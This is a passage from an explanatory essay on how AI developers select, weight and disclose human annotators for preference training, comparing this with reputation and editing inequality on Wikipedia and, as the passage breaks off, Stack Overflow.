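The reliability estimates so far compare a person with other people, or with a model trained on other people's choices. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing annotators with themselves. Someone who disagrees with others may have different values, but someone who gives opposite answers to the same question on different days may have no settled view for the model to learn.

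The idea of non-attitudes comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. He called these answers "non-attitudes", given by people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as a misread question.

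In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, researchers found 44 cases where the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated an ordinary greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences and four to artifacts, and judged only one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the breakdown doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

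Their other source was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs that a single researcher judged equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. But the average ratings of those two prompts were 15 points apart, so many annotators may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

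Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building the tests into future datasets. Annotators would see 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between, and more thorough versions would vary the wording or the order of the answers. A developer could use each annotator's average or worst result as a reliability score, then weight that person's labels by the score. They estimate that the basic version would add 5% to 10% to the cost of annotation. They have not tested whether the weights produce a better model.

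Dissenters would keep much more influence under weights of this kind than under consensus scoring. In the earlier example, with a majority of seven annotators and a minority of three, all ten report their own view correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, each annotator gives the same answer twice on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of repeated yes-or-no questions. All ten therefore get the same weight, and the minority keeps 30% of the total. Consensus scoring cut that share to 14% when the two groups differed on a quarter of the items.

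Self-consistency checks can miss unreliable annotators. Someone who always picks the first option passes every repeat unless the developer also swaps the order, and someone who misunderstands "helpful" the same way every time will also pass. Careful people can also fail. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person repeats their choice only 61% of the time when the answers are one point apart, compared with 79% when they are two points apart, so an annotator who happens to get closer pairs will look less reliable. The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats gives only a rough estimate. Someone who matched their earlier answer on 16 of 20 items could plausibly have a true rate from 58% to 92%.

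### What filtering did to the harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also used a different measure to examine what would happen if a developer dropped inconsistent annotators. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided that by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings.

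This ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who rates every privacy prompt at about 80 gets a low ratio and counts as consistent. One who gives 10 to a mild request and 90 to a dangerous one gets a higher ratio for telling them apart.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

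The paper also states that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix supports a lower figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from. The filter also removed half of all annotators, far more than the least consistent few.

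Even the smaller effects are large enough to matter to a developer, and they all go in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all annotators alike gives too much weight to unstable, permissive judgments. That follows only if the stricter ratings are better, and the data include no test of this. A measure that gives higher scores to uniform ratings within a theme will tend to favor people who regard a whole subject as dangerous.

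It is harder to say whether consistency differs between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in the ratio among 97 annotators, and they concluded that no simple screening by trait would work. But the annotators' ratios varied little, so even a small gap between groups could affect who passes a cutoff. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, which is about half the standard deviation between annotators. If that estimate were exact and half the annotators were women, a cutoff at the median would keep about 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The true gap could be zero or twice as large, so the estimate can't establish or rule out such an effect.

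Equal pass rates across demographic groups would not rule out a shift in influence, because people in the same group can disagree about harm. Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits, considered individually, explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, although people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings. Filtering by the ratio could give more influence to people who see more harm, even if every demographic group kept its share of the annotators.

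## How AI companies select and grade paid annotators

A company can favor annotators it considers reliable without using a weighting formula, by hiring them, giving them more work and dismissing the others. These decisions give some annotators more influence than others, even if the company gives every judgment it collects the same weight.

Companies usually start by giving annotators a screening test. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that developers look for a good level of education and excellent English. Those who pass receive written guidelines and start work. The company may mix in gold questions, which have known answers, and check how often an annotator agrees with other people. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers use agreement among annotators to check that their feedback is consistent, and agreement with experts to decide which annotators to keep.

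A company can also promote trusted annotators to review other people's work. Suppose ten annotators each label 100 items, and one reviewer checks all 1,000 and changes any label they think is wrong. If the dataset lists only the original annotators, they appear to have equal shares and an effective number of 10, although the reviewer decided the final label on every item.

### OpenAI's screening test

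InstructGPT is still one of the best-documented cases. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. Candidates faced four tests:

1. They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
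2. They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. They wrote answers to prompts that needed tact, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third, then made the final choice by judgment, using anonymized results. The fourth test was meant to broaden the team, since the company could not legally hire by demographic group. Coyne sees a minor conflict here, because a company that wants annotators to apply its own judgment has little reason to ask what they know about other groups.

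A 75% agreement cutoff is demanding, and an annotator who fell below it was not necessarily careless. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so they might have struggled to pass a test graded by a colleague. The two tasks differed, though, and the screening questions may have been clearer than ordinary work.

Each contractor who passed had a lot of influence. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 per contractor if they shared the work equally. A contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons, but the training formula averaged these so that every prompt counted the same. To save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons, so nobody could outvote that person or see from the data where contractors disagreed.

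Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. They acknowledge that the team did not represent everyone who would use the models. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three-quarters were under 35.

### Annotators who skipped the test

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. These "held-out" annotators helped evaluate the finished models but produced no training data. Like the screened group, they strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on. They agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, a gap larger than the stated margins of error.

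This result is reassuring about the model because it shows that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 hand-picked people. It reflects less well on the test, since people who never took it agreed with each other at least as often as those who passed. Their higher agreement rate could reflect easier comparisons, however, and the researchers also wanted people who would notice harmful content, which agreement rates don't measure.

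In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of people outside its training data. They split their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by people in their training groups and 69.6% by people in the group left out. The small difference suggests that no single group's taste dominated. But all of these annotators had supplied training data, so the experiment can't show what the screening excluded.

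The comparison with unscreened annotators has a different weakness, which is that it mainly measured which models people preferred. People can agree on the better model while disagreeing about individual answers, as they did in the MultiPref dataset. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 so clearly that people with quite different values could have chosen it. A fairer test of the screening would compare the choices of screened and unscreened annotators on controversial prompts.

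### Anthropic's busiest workers

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. They found writing easier to check than choices between answers, and they deliberately avoided selecting people by agreement. They invited only US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, because work from its general and international pools had looked considerably worse in informal spot checks.

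The researchers then reviewed only the 20 or so most prolific workers, so an annotator had to produce a lot of work to be considered for the list of people to keep. The first part of the finished dataset contains about 86,000 comparisons. If those 20 people supplied 80% of it, they made an average of about 3,400 comparisons each.

How workers were paid probably added to the imbalance. Bai and colleagues also hired people on Upwork, where hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful conversations. Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid by the task, produced data much faster and accounted for about 80% of the datasets.

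A minority of workers also did most of the work in Anthropic's red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find and fix weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts, and that about 50 of them made about 80% of these. Those 50 averaged around 620 attempts each, and the others averaged fewer than 30. The effective number of workers was at most 78, far below 324 but well above the limit of about 31 for Bai and colleagues' data.

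Workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could choose to do more sets, so the fastest and most eager workers ended up with most of the influence, even without a reputation score.

The researchers chose not to define "harmful" and let the workers decide which of two answers was worse. They used some of those choices to train a model that scored answers for harmlessness, then used its scores both to make other models safer and to measure how well the attacks had worked. When they controlled for very prolific workers, their main findings about which models were easier to attack hardly changed. But that check doesn't show whether training on a different 50 people's choices would have changed how the scoring model rated harmlessness.

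It is also impossible to find out who the 50 were. Only 115 workers completed a demographic survey, and because it was anonymous, the researchers could not connect the answers to anyone's attacks. About two-thirds of respondents had a degree, twice the share among US adults, but the busiest workers may or may not have been typical of that group.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

Another way to gather preference data is to let anyone take part. LAION, a German non-profit, began the OpenAssistant project in 2022, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more than 13,000 volunteers contributed in 35 languages. They wrote and rated conversations, and a public leaderboard showed who had contributed most. A leaderboard replaces pay as an incentive, and it too is likely to concentrate the work among the keenest people.

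The main difference from the companies' projects is that the published data includes an identifier for each contributor. Outsiders can therefore count how much each volunteer did, calculate the Gini coefficient or the effective number of contributors, and train a model without the busiest people to see what changes. They can't do this with data a company keeps private.

Open recruitment did not produce a cross-section of the public. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf et al., 2023) reports a survey of 270 volunteers, who were mostly male but varied in education and in their reasons for helping. More than 95% were glad to have contributed, and for about 40% it was their first open-source project. The researchers advertised the survey on the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, and expected active volunteers to be more likely to answer. Respondents made up only about 2% of all volunteers,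 so the survey describes the enthusiasts better than the many who tried the site briefly and left.

### Competent work or control

Companies have good reasons to select annotators who agree with them. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A few gold questions about broken links would have caught this, and few people would call that screening a loss of diversity. Bai and colleagues also considered the 63% agreement between researchers and workers poor compared with similar projects, including InstructGPT. Although the tasks differed, the comparison is consistent with the claim that screening and close supervision produce work more faithful to the guidelines.

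Detailed guidelines can help too. Coyne points out that annotators who are told only to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whose idea of harm to apply. Some will follow what they take to be company policy, and others will follow their own conscience or the standards of their community. The reward model then learns a mixture of these standards that nobody chose. Telling annotators which standard to apply, and checking that they apply it, avoids this.

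But the same steps give control to whoever writes the guidelines and the gold answers. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues warn in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024) that a few people's opinions can end up as universal values when annotators or guideline writers decide what a model should do. Their example is the claim that immigrants are to blame for all of a country's problems, which some people would call hate speech and others a political opinion. If a company writes one of these views into its gold answers, a candidate who holds the other will look like a poor annotator.

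When OpenAI collected training data for InstructGPT, it told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An answer that helped someone do something harmful could therefore be rated highly in training and poorly in evaluation, even by the same person with the same values.

The guidelines may also have made InstructGPT hedge more than its developers wanted. The model sometimes hedged at length when a question had a fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a line in the instructions affected how the model answered questions on many subjects.

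The evidence that selection improves competence is compatible with the evidence that it increases control, because the more faithfully annotators follow the guidelines, the more the model reflects the people who wrote them. Agreement with the researchers would rise whether selection removed carelessness or dissent, so high agreement doesn't show which it has done more to remove. A company could test this by choosing one group for agreement with its researchers and another by attention checks that involve no opinions, giving both the same instructions, and comparing their choices on contested prompts. OpenAI's unscreened group came close to providing this test, but the published results were mostly about which model won.

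Removing dissent is a defect only if the company wanted the labels to reflect more than its own judgment. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that their researchers, annotators or customers were the right source of preferences. They also suggested giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text would particularly affect that group. But because most comparisons had only one label, they could rarely have seen where such weighting would matter.

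### Experts and AI judges

By 2025, companies were also paying for specialist knowledge. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) mentions new suppliers such as Turing and Mercor. It also mentions Meta's deal for Scale AI, which tied a major supplier of annotators to one developer. Reboot's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, written by someone whose job includes training models on expert data, describes work for which Mercor and another supplier, Surge, advertised $50 an hour. Experts try to write problems that current models can't solve, and if the model answers correctly, they may earn nothing for an hour's effort.

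This arrangement screens experts partly by whether they can write problems the model can't solve. As models improve, fewer people can do this, so the pool of paid experts should narrow even if the supplier never raises its formal requirements. This screening is easy to justify for mathematics, since others can check the answers. The essay is one person's account and concerns reasoning problems. It doesn't show that companies choose the same people to judge tone, politics or offence, where a credential is much weaker evidence of good judgment.

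Experts can also have influence without grading many answers. They can, for example, write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet, which other people or an AI model then apply. A single rubric can affect thousands of grades, but a count of labels per person would credit those grades to whoever applied the rubric, not its author.

AI judges replace some annotators altogether. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic used human choices to train models to be helpful but AI feedback to train them to be harmless. The developers had a model, instead of a crowdworker, pick the less harmful of two answers using a list of written principles. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and cost much less.

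Replacing annotators with an AI judge that follows written principles avoids relying on 20 busy workers but concentrates influence even further. A crowdworker who misunderstands a guideline affects only the pairs they label, while a change to one principle can affect every pair. The *Reflections* review concludes that this moves important decisions to the AI judge and the people who write its instructions. One advantage of written principles over a private list of preferred workers is that a company can publish them for others to criticize.

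The principles only partly determine the AI judge's decisions, because a model has to interpret words such as "harmful", and its interpretation comes largely from the text it was first trained on. Coyne describes a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group selects the principles, chosen because it is representative or has some other claim to legitimacy. The AI judge then applies that group's judgment instead of the company's, provided it interprets the principles as the group intended.

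Both AI judges and human annotators were still in use in 2026. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 to follow values that it had set out in a constitution. According to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies, Anthropic engaged workers to do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. How much each source of feedback contributes is not public.

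### What companies disclose

Companies now publish less about their annotators than they did in early papers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found details of how InstructGPT's annotators were hired and screened and of their demographics, but no further details for GPT-4 and later work. The table compares the early projects with two models from 2025.

| Project | Annotators | How the developer chose them | Shares of work |
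|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Agreement with researchers, writing, self-assessment | Not reported |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless training (2022) | About 20 prolific workers, plus others | Platform qualification, then spot checks of writing | About 20 people made 80% |
| Anthropic, red teaming (2022) | 324 | Recruited from two platforms | About 50 people made 80% |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | More than 13,000 | Open to volunteers | Anyone can calculate them from the data |
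| OpenAI o3 (2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Claude 4 (2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The 2025 entries come from the research behind Wan and colleagues' index, which scored 13 companies on 100 questions about transparency. Three of the questions cover the main sources of human-made data, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no points on any of the three. The company had said only that its "human trainers and researchers" supplied some of the data.

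Anthropic gave slightly more information but also scored zero on all three. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it gets human-generated data from its own teams and from various outside suppliers, which it did not name. Anthropic called further details proprietary and said it withheld them to protect its competitive position. It did publish wellbeing standards for crowdworkers. The scorers knew that Anthropic's earlier papers had described instructions to annotators, but gave no credit for this because it was unclear whether the company still used those instructions.

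Companies earned an average of 31% of the points for disclosing how they acquired data, but scores varied widely. OpenAI earned 8% and Anthropic 25%, while AI21 Labs earned 92% and IBM 100%. Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences that companies can choose how much to reveal. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and some of the others became stricter.

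Even a perfect score on the index would leave the main question about influence unanswered, because the index doesn't cover how many annotators a company used, how it chose or dismissed them, or how much of the work the busiest ones did. A company can earn the point for working conditions by disclosing that it doesn't know them. This is a reasonable way to record what companies don't know about their supply chains, but it means a developer can score as fully transparent without knowing who annotated its data.

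*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reviewed papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 and found that academic researchers also often left out annotators' pay, demographics and training, and how they checked quality. The review cautions that researchers may have done checks they didn't report. Similarly, a lack of disclosure from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't show that a few people still supply most of their data, as they did at Anthropic in 2022.

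*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that the law should explicitly require detailed disclosure about the workers behind training data in order to protect them. It cites reports of Kenyan annotators who did traumatic work without job security. Rules written for that purpose would reveal pay and conditions, but not necessarily how influence is distributed among annotators. The rules could also require companies to disclose the number of annotators, the share of work done by the busiest tenth of them, and the proportion removed for disagreeing with gold answers. A company could publish all of these figures without naming a worker or a supplier.

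## Wikipedia: standing earned through edits that last

Wikipedia's contributors, called editors, are volunteers. No company screens them or compares their work with an answer key, and anyone can change most articles without creating an account. A sentence stays in an article only as long as other editors leave it there, so an editor's influence depends on how much of their work the others keep.

Wikipedia has no official reputation score. *Analyzing and Visualizing the Semantic Coverage of Wikipedia and Its Authors* contrasts it with sites such as eBay and Slashdot, where a fixed formula turns users' assessments of one another into a reputation. Wikipedia's editors earn their reputations by dealing with one another, and the study calls the most respected editors a merit-based "aristocracy" with several layers of privilege.

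### What each rank may do

Wikipedia's user access levels page describes these layers for the English edition. The table lists the main ones, with their membership in April 2024.

| Rank | How an editor gets it | What it allows | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | 4 days and 10 edits | Creating articles, editing lightly protected pages | 2.38 million, mostly inactive |
| Extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits | Editing more strictly protected pages | 70,049 |
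| Pending changes reviewer | On request | Approving newcomers' edits to certain pages before the public sees them | 7,966 |
| Rollbacker | On request | Undoing a run of edits by one person in a single step | 6,824 |
| Administrator | Community discussion and vote | Deleting and protecting pages, blocking people, granting most lower ranks | 861 |
| Bureaucrat | Community discussion and vote | Appointing administrators | 17 |

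The edit thresholds measure persistence, not quality. An editor can qualify by correcting 500 commas as readily as by writing 500 paragraphs, but can lose the rank for making trivial edits just to reach it.

Strict protection can exclude most of Wikipedia's editors. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that more than 250,000 people edit Wikipedia in a given month, over three times the number who held extended confirmed rank in 2024. Wikipedia created that rank mainly to deal with disputes, so the pool of eligible editors is smallest on some of the most disputed subjects.

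Administrators officially have no more say over an article's content than anyone else. But they can decide who may edit it, and by convention they also judge the outcome of some discussions, such as those about whether to delete a page.

### WikiTrust's score

Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, showed how to compute authors' reputations from the edit history alone. Their system became known as WikiTrust. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their work and lose it when later editors undo it. Each later editor's verdict has a weight of ln(1 + R), where R is that editor's reputation.

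One rule rewards text that survives. For each of the next ten versions saved by someone else, the author gains

7.85 × (share of the added words still there) × (words added)^0.6 × ln(1 + R).

Another rule covers all changes, including deletions, rearrangements and repairs of vandalism, and looks at the next three versions. Let d(x, y) be roughly the number of words someone must insert, delete, replace or move to turn version x into version y. If an author turns "old" into "new" and a later editor leaves "later", the starting value is

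(2.2 × d(old, later) − d(new, later)) / d(old, new).

This is negative only if the later version is much closer to the old one than to the new one, so authors usually still get credit when others rewrite their work. WikiTrust multiplies negative values by about 19. It then multiplies the result by 5.23, by d(old, new)^0.6 and by the later editor's weight.

Suppose someone adds 100 words, and the next editor either keeps them all or deletes them all, with no other change large enough to matter. The two rules together give these results:

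| Next editor's reputation | Weight | Author's gain if the words stay | Author's loss if they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a newcomer) | 0.095 | 29 | 151 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1,416 | 7,306 |
| 22,026 (the maximum) | 10 | 3,068 | 15,830 |

A top-ranked editor's verdict counts about 105 times as much as a newcomer's, and would count about 220,000 times as much without the logarithm. The logarithm also protects top-ranked editors when their scores fall. If an editor with the maximum score lost 15,830 points, their weight would fall only from 10 to 8.7.

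Adler and de Alfaro wanted reputable editors to be able to remove spam without fear of revenge, so a newcomer who deletes 100 words by a top-ranked editor lowers that editor's score by less than 1%. But a newcomer with a sound objection has as little effect as a spammer. Newcomers also have to start near zero, the same level as proven offenders, because offenders could otherwise recover their standing by opening new accounts.

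### Whether the score predicted anything

The researchers chose the constants using the Italian Wikipedia and then tested the system on the French one, which had 4.8 million revisions. For each edit, they compared the author's reputation at the time with how long the edit lasted. Leaving out anonymous authors and weighting edits by the amount of text changed, they found that 5.7% of edits were short-lived, meaning that others undid them almost completely within a few versions. The figure was 23.9% among authors with low reputations.

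The score therefore helped predict which edits would be removed quickly, though about three-quarters of low-reputation authors' edits were not. Counting an author's past edits worked nearly as well, since 21.6% of edits by people with low counts were short-lived. Adler and de Alfaro argue that edit counts would stop working as a reputation score once people knew about them, because editors would make pointless edits to raise their totals.

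Seven volunteers also rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia. They judged 66% of low-reputation authors' short-lived edits to be bad, but only 16% of other authors' short-lived edits. This suggests that the score measured quality as well as survival. But an edit's survival can be a poor guide to its quality, since the volunteers considered 68% of the higher-reputation authors' short-lived edits good. Editors remove good text for many reasons, for example when newer events make it outdated.

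Like consensus scoring, WikiTrust rewards agreement with other people, and its predictions would look accurate even if editors were simply quicker to undo strangers' work. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025), which covers more than 150 language editions, found that the most active editors faced fewer reversals on science and cooking but more on conspiracy theories and controversies. A score based on whether edits survive could therefore penalize careful editors for working on disputed subjects.

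WikiTrust became a browser add-on that colored doubtful text orange. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, was considering it in 2009, but the project appeared inactive by 2012 and its server was offline by 2017. Research such as *Cross-language Wikipedia Editing of Okinawa, Japan* (2015) continued to use its method of measuring how long edits last.

### A small share of a very large crowd

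Even without a score, a small share of editors contributes most of Wikipedia. The communication researchers Sorin Matei and Brian Britt found that the top 1% of editors wrote about 80% of the content in its first ten years, according to Purdue University's *Results of Wikipedia study may surprise* (2017). *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 0.08% of English Wikipedia's editors with at least 1,000 edits had made 61% of all edits, including those by automated accounts.

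These percentages make the group of heavy editors sound smaller than it is. Seo and colleagues' dataset of them has about 52,000 accounts, while Anthropic's early preference data came mostly from about 20 people. Counting one-time editors also exaggerates the inequality. *Teams without teams* (2026), which examines 52,437 medical articles, found that about two-thirds of nearly two million editors had made a single edit.

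The most active editors are not necessarily the best. Yun, Lee and Jeong (2016), in *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia*, studied 863 projects run by the Wikimedia Foundation. On average, inequality in edits, measured by the Gini coefficient, reached about 0.8 within the first 10,000 edits and stayed high. They reproduced this pattern with simulated editors who did not differ in talent. These editors gradually lost interest, but the more they had already edited, the more likely they were to edit again.

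Influence is less concentrated over time if the people at the top keep changing. Matei compares them to the leading group in the Tour de France, where riders fall back and others take over. Yun and colleagues found more continuity, with leading groups that formed early in a project and were still active years later.

Wikipedia has fewer regular editors than it did at its peak. *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (Eppstein, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 60,000 people made at least five edits in April 2007, compared with 35,000 to 40,000 a month in 2023. Participation in rule-making has shrunk even more. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of active users who took part in discussions of policies and project pages fell from 7% at the peak to 0.8% in June 2025. These discussions also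 affect editors who take no part in them, because editors cite the resulting policies when they remove other people's text.

### Entrenched leaders and rejected newcomers

Concentrated work is not the same as concentrated power. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) examined power directly, testing an old sociological claim that organizations become oligarchies as they grow. It used data from 2004 to 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a commercial host of sites written by volunteers, much like Wikipedia. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of registered contributors was associated with 19% lower odds of appointing a new administrator.

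As wikis grew, existing administrators also did more of the administrative work and reverted more edits by experienced contributors, even after the researchers controlled for how many edits those contributors made. Fewer appointments might only mean that a wiki had enough administrators, but the reverts are harder to explain that way. The results are averages, and some wikis looked considerably more democratic than others.

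A small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation and blocked editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares it with Serbian Wikipedia, which was similar in size and age but largely avoided such a takeover. The study, based on interviews, attributes the difference partly to Croatian Wikipedia's reliance on personal relationships instead of formal rules. Formal ranks and procedures can therefore protect a community from its leaders, though they can also entrench those leaders.

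Newcomers can lose influence without anyone seizing control. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, judged by hand whether sampled newcomers to English Wikipedia had edited in good faith. The proportion who did had stayed fairly steady since 2006, but experienced editors and automated tools were rejecting more of these good-faith newcomers' work. Newcomers whose early edits were rejected were less likely to stay. The tools protected articles from vandalism, but they also reduced the number of well-meaning people who might have become established editors.

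### What experienced and divided editors add

Defenders can point out that experienced editors know the sourcing rules and repair damage, and that readers benefit when careful work outlasts careless work. The volunteers' ratings of short-lived edits support this defense. Giving every visitor equal control over every page would also give equal control to vandals and paid promoters.

Experienced editors don't have to agree with one another, either. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) estimated editors' politics from how much they contributed to liberal and conservative articles. Politically balanced teams with strong views on both sides wrote better articles than like-minded teams. The difference was clearest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and science. The mixed teams debated longer and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often.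 But good articles may attract editors from both sides, so the study doesn't prove that the mix of views made the articles better.

If it did, the number of active editors matters less than whether they hold different views and can all remain active. A survival score would be a poor way to choose such a team, because more of the smaller side's edits would be undone and its members would lose weight.

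### From articles to AI models

AI developers have often given Wikipedia more weight in training than its share of the available text. In the training of GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), Wikipedia made up about 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available, or 0.6%, but 3% of the text the model was trained on. Training covered Wikipedia more than three times, but less than half of the largest collection of web pages. If 1% of editors had written 80% of that Wikipedia text, their words would have made up about 2.4% of GPT-3's training text.

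Wikipedia also influenced which other pages models learned from. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wikipedia made up 4.5% of the training mix for a family of Meta models. For part of the web data, the developers also trained a classifier to keep only pages that resembled those Wikipedia cites as references. Editors' arguments over which sources were reliable enough for an encyclopedia therefore also helped define what counted as good text for a language model.

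Wikipedia's direct share of training data has since become much smaller in some models, because it grows slowly while training sets have reached trillions of tokens. It makes up less than 0.1% of the main pre-training mix for Olmo 3, though copies and paraphrases elsewhere on the web add to its presence. Large companies still pay for its data. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers of its paid data service. Chatbots that search the web can also read the latest version of an article while answering. Reeves and colleagues note that English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block content written by language models, which should help keep the articles a record of human judgment.

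Wikipedia could affect a model's facts, framing or values. In an answer about a strike, for example, the number of workers who walked out is a fact, the choice to emphasize their pay or the disruption to the public is framing, and a judgment about whether they were right to strike reflects values.

The evidence is strongest for facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that models answered a question more accurately when more of their training documents were relevant to it. Accuracy fell when the researchers retrained a model without those documents. For many obscure subjects, a Wikipedia article may be one of the few documents available, so the handful of people who wrote it could determine much of what a model learns about the subject.

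Some evidence suggests that language models pick up Wikipedia's framing. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), David Rozado found that Wikipedia's articles tended to mention right-leaning public figures in somewhat more negative terms than left-leaning ones, and that an OpenAI language model had partly similar associations. But the model could have learned these associations from newspapers and other websites, so the similarity doesn't show that Wikipedia was the source.

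The case for an influence on values is weaker still. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports that models' answers to a political questionnaire shifted after further training on partisan news and social media. Ordinary text can therefore change a model's apparent opinions, but the researchers chose this text for its partisanship, whereas Wikipedia requires editors to describe disputes neutrally. A model might still learn habits with moral consequences from Wikipedia, such as giving more space to views that get serious attention in established sources. Later training on human preferences could strengthen or reverse those habits. Some developers have also used reverted edits at that stage, as examples of worse text.

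## Stack Overflow: points, privileges and training data

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has had an official reputation score since it opened in 2008, unlike Wikipedia, which never adopted one. Contributors earn points when others vote for what they write, and the points unlock powers over other people's posts. The site is part of Stack Exchange, a network that covers many other subjects. AI developers have used the network's votes as ready-made judgments of which answer is better, so the rules about points also affect what some models learn.

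### What points buy

Users gain 10 points for each upvote on their questions and answers and lose 2 for each downvote. When an asker accepts an answer, the person who wrote it gains another 15 points and the asker gains 2. Downvoting an answer also takes 1 point from the voter, a penalty that Stack Overflow's *Important reputation rule changes* (2010) explains as a way to discourage downvotes.

The table lists the main powers. Its last column gives the number of upvotes a new contributor would need to gain each one, starting from 1 point and earning points only from upvotes.

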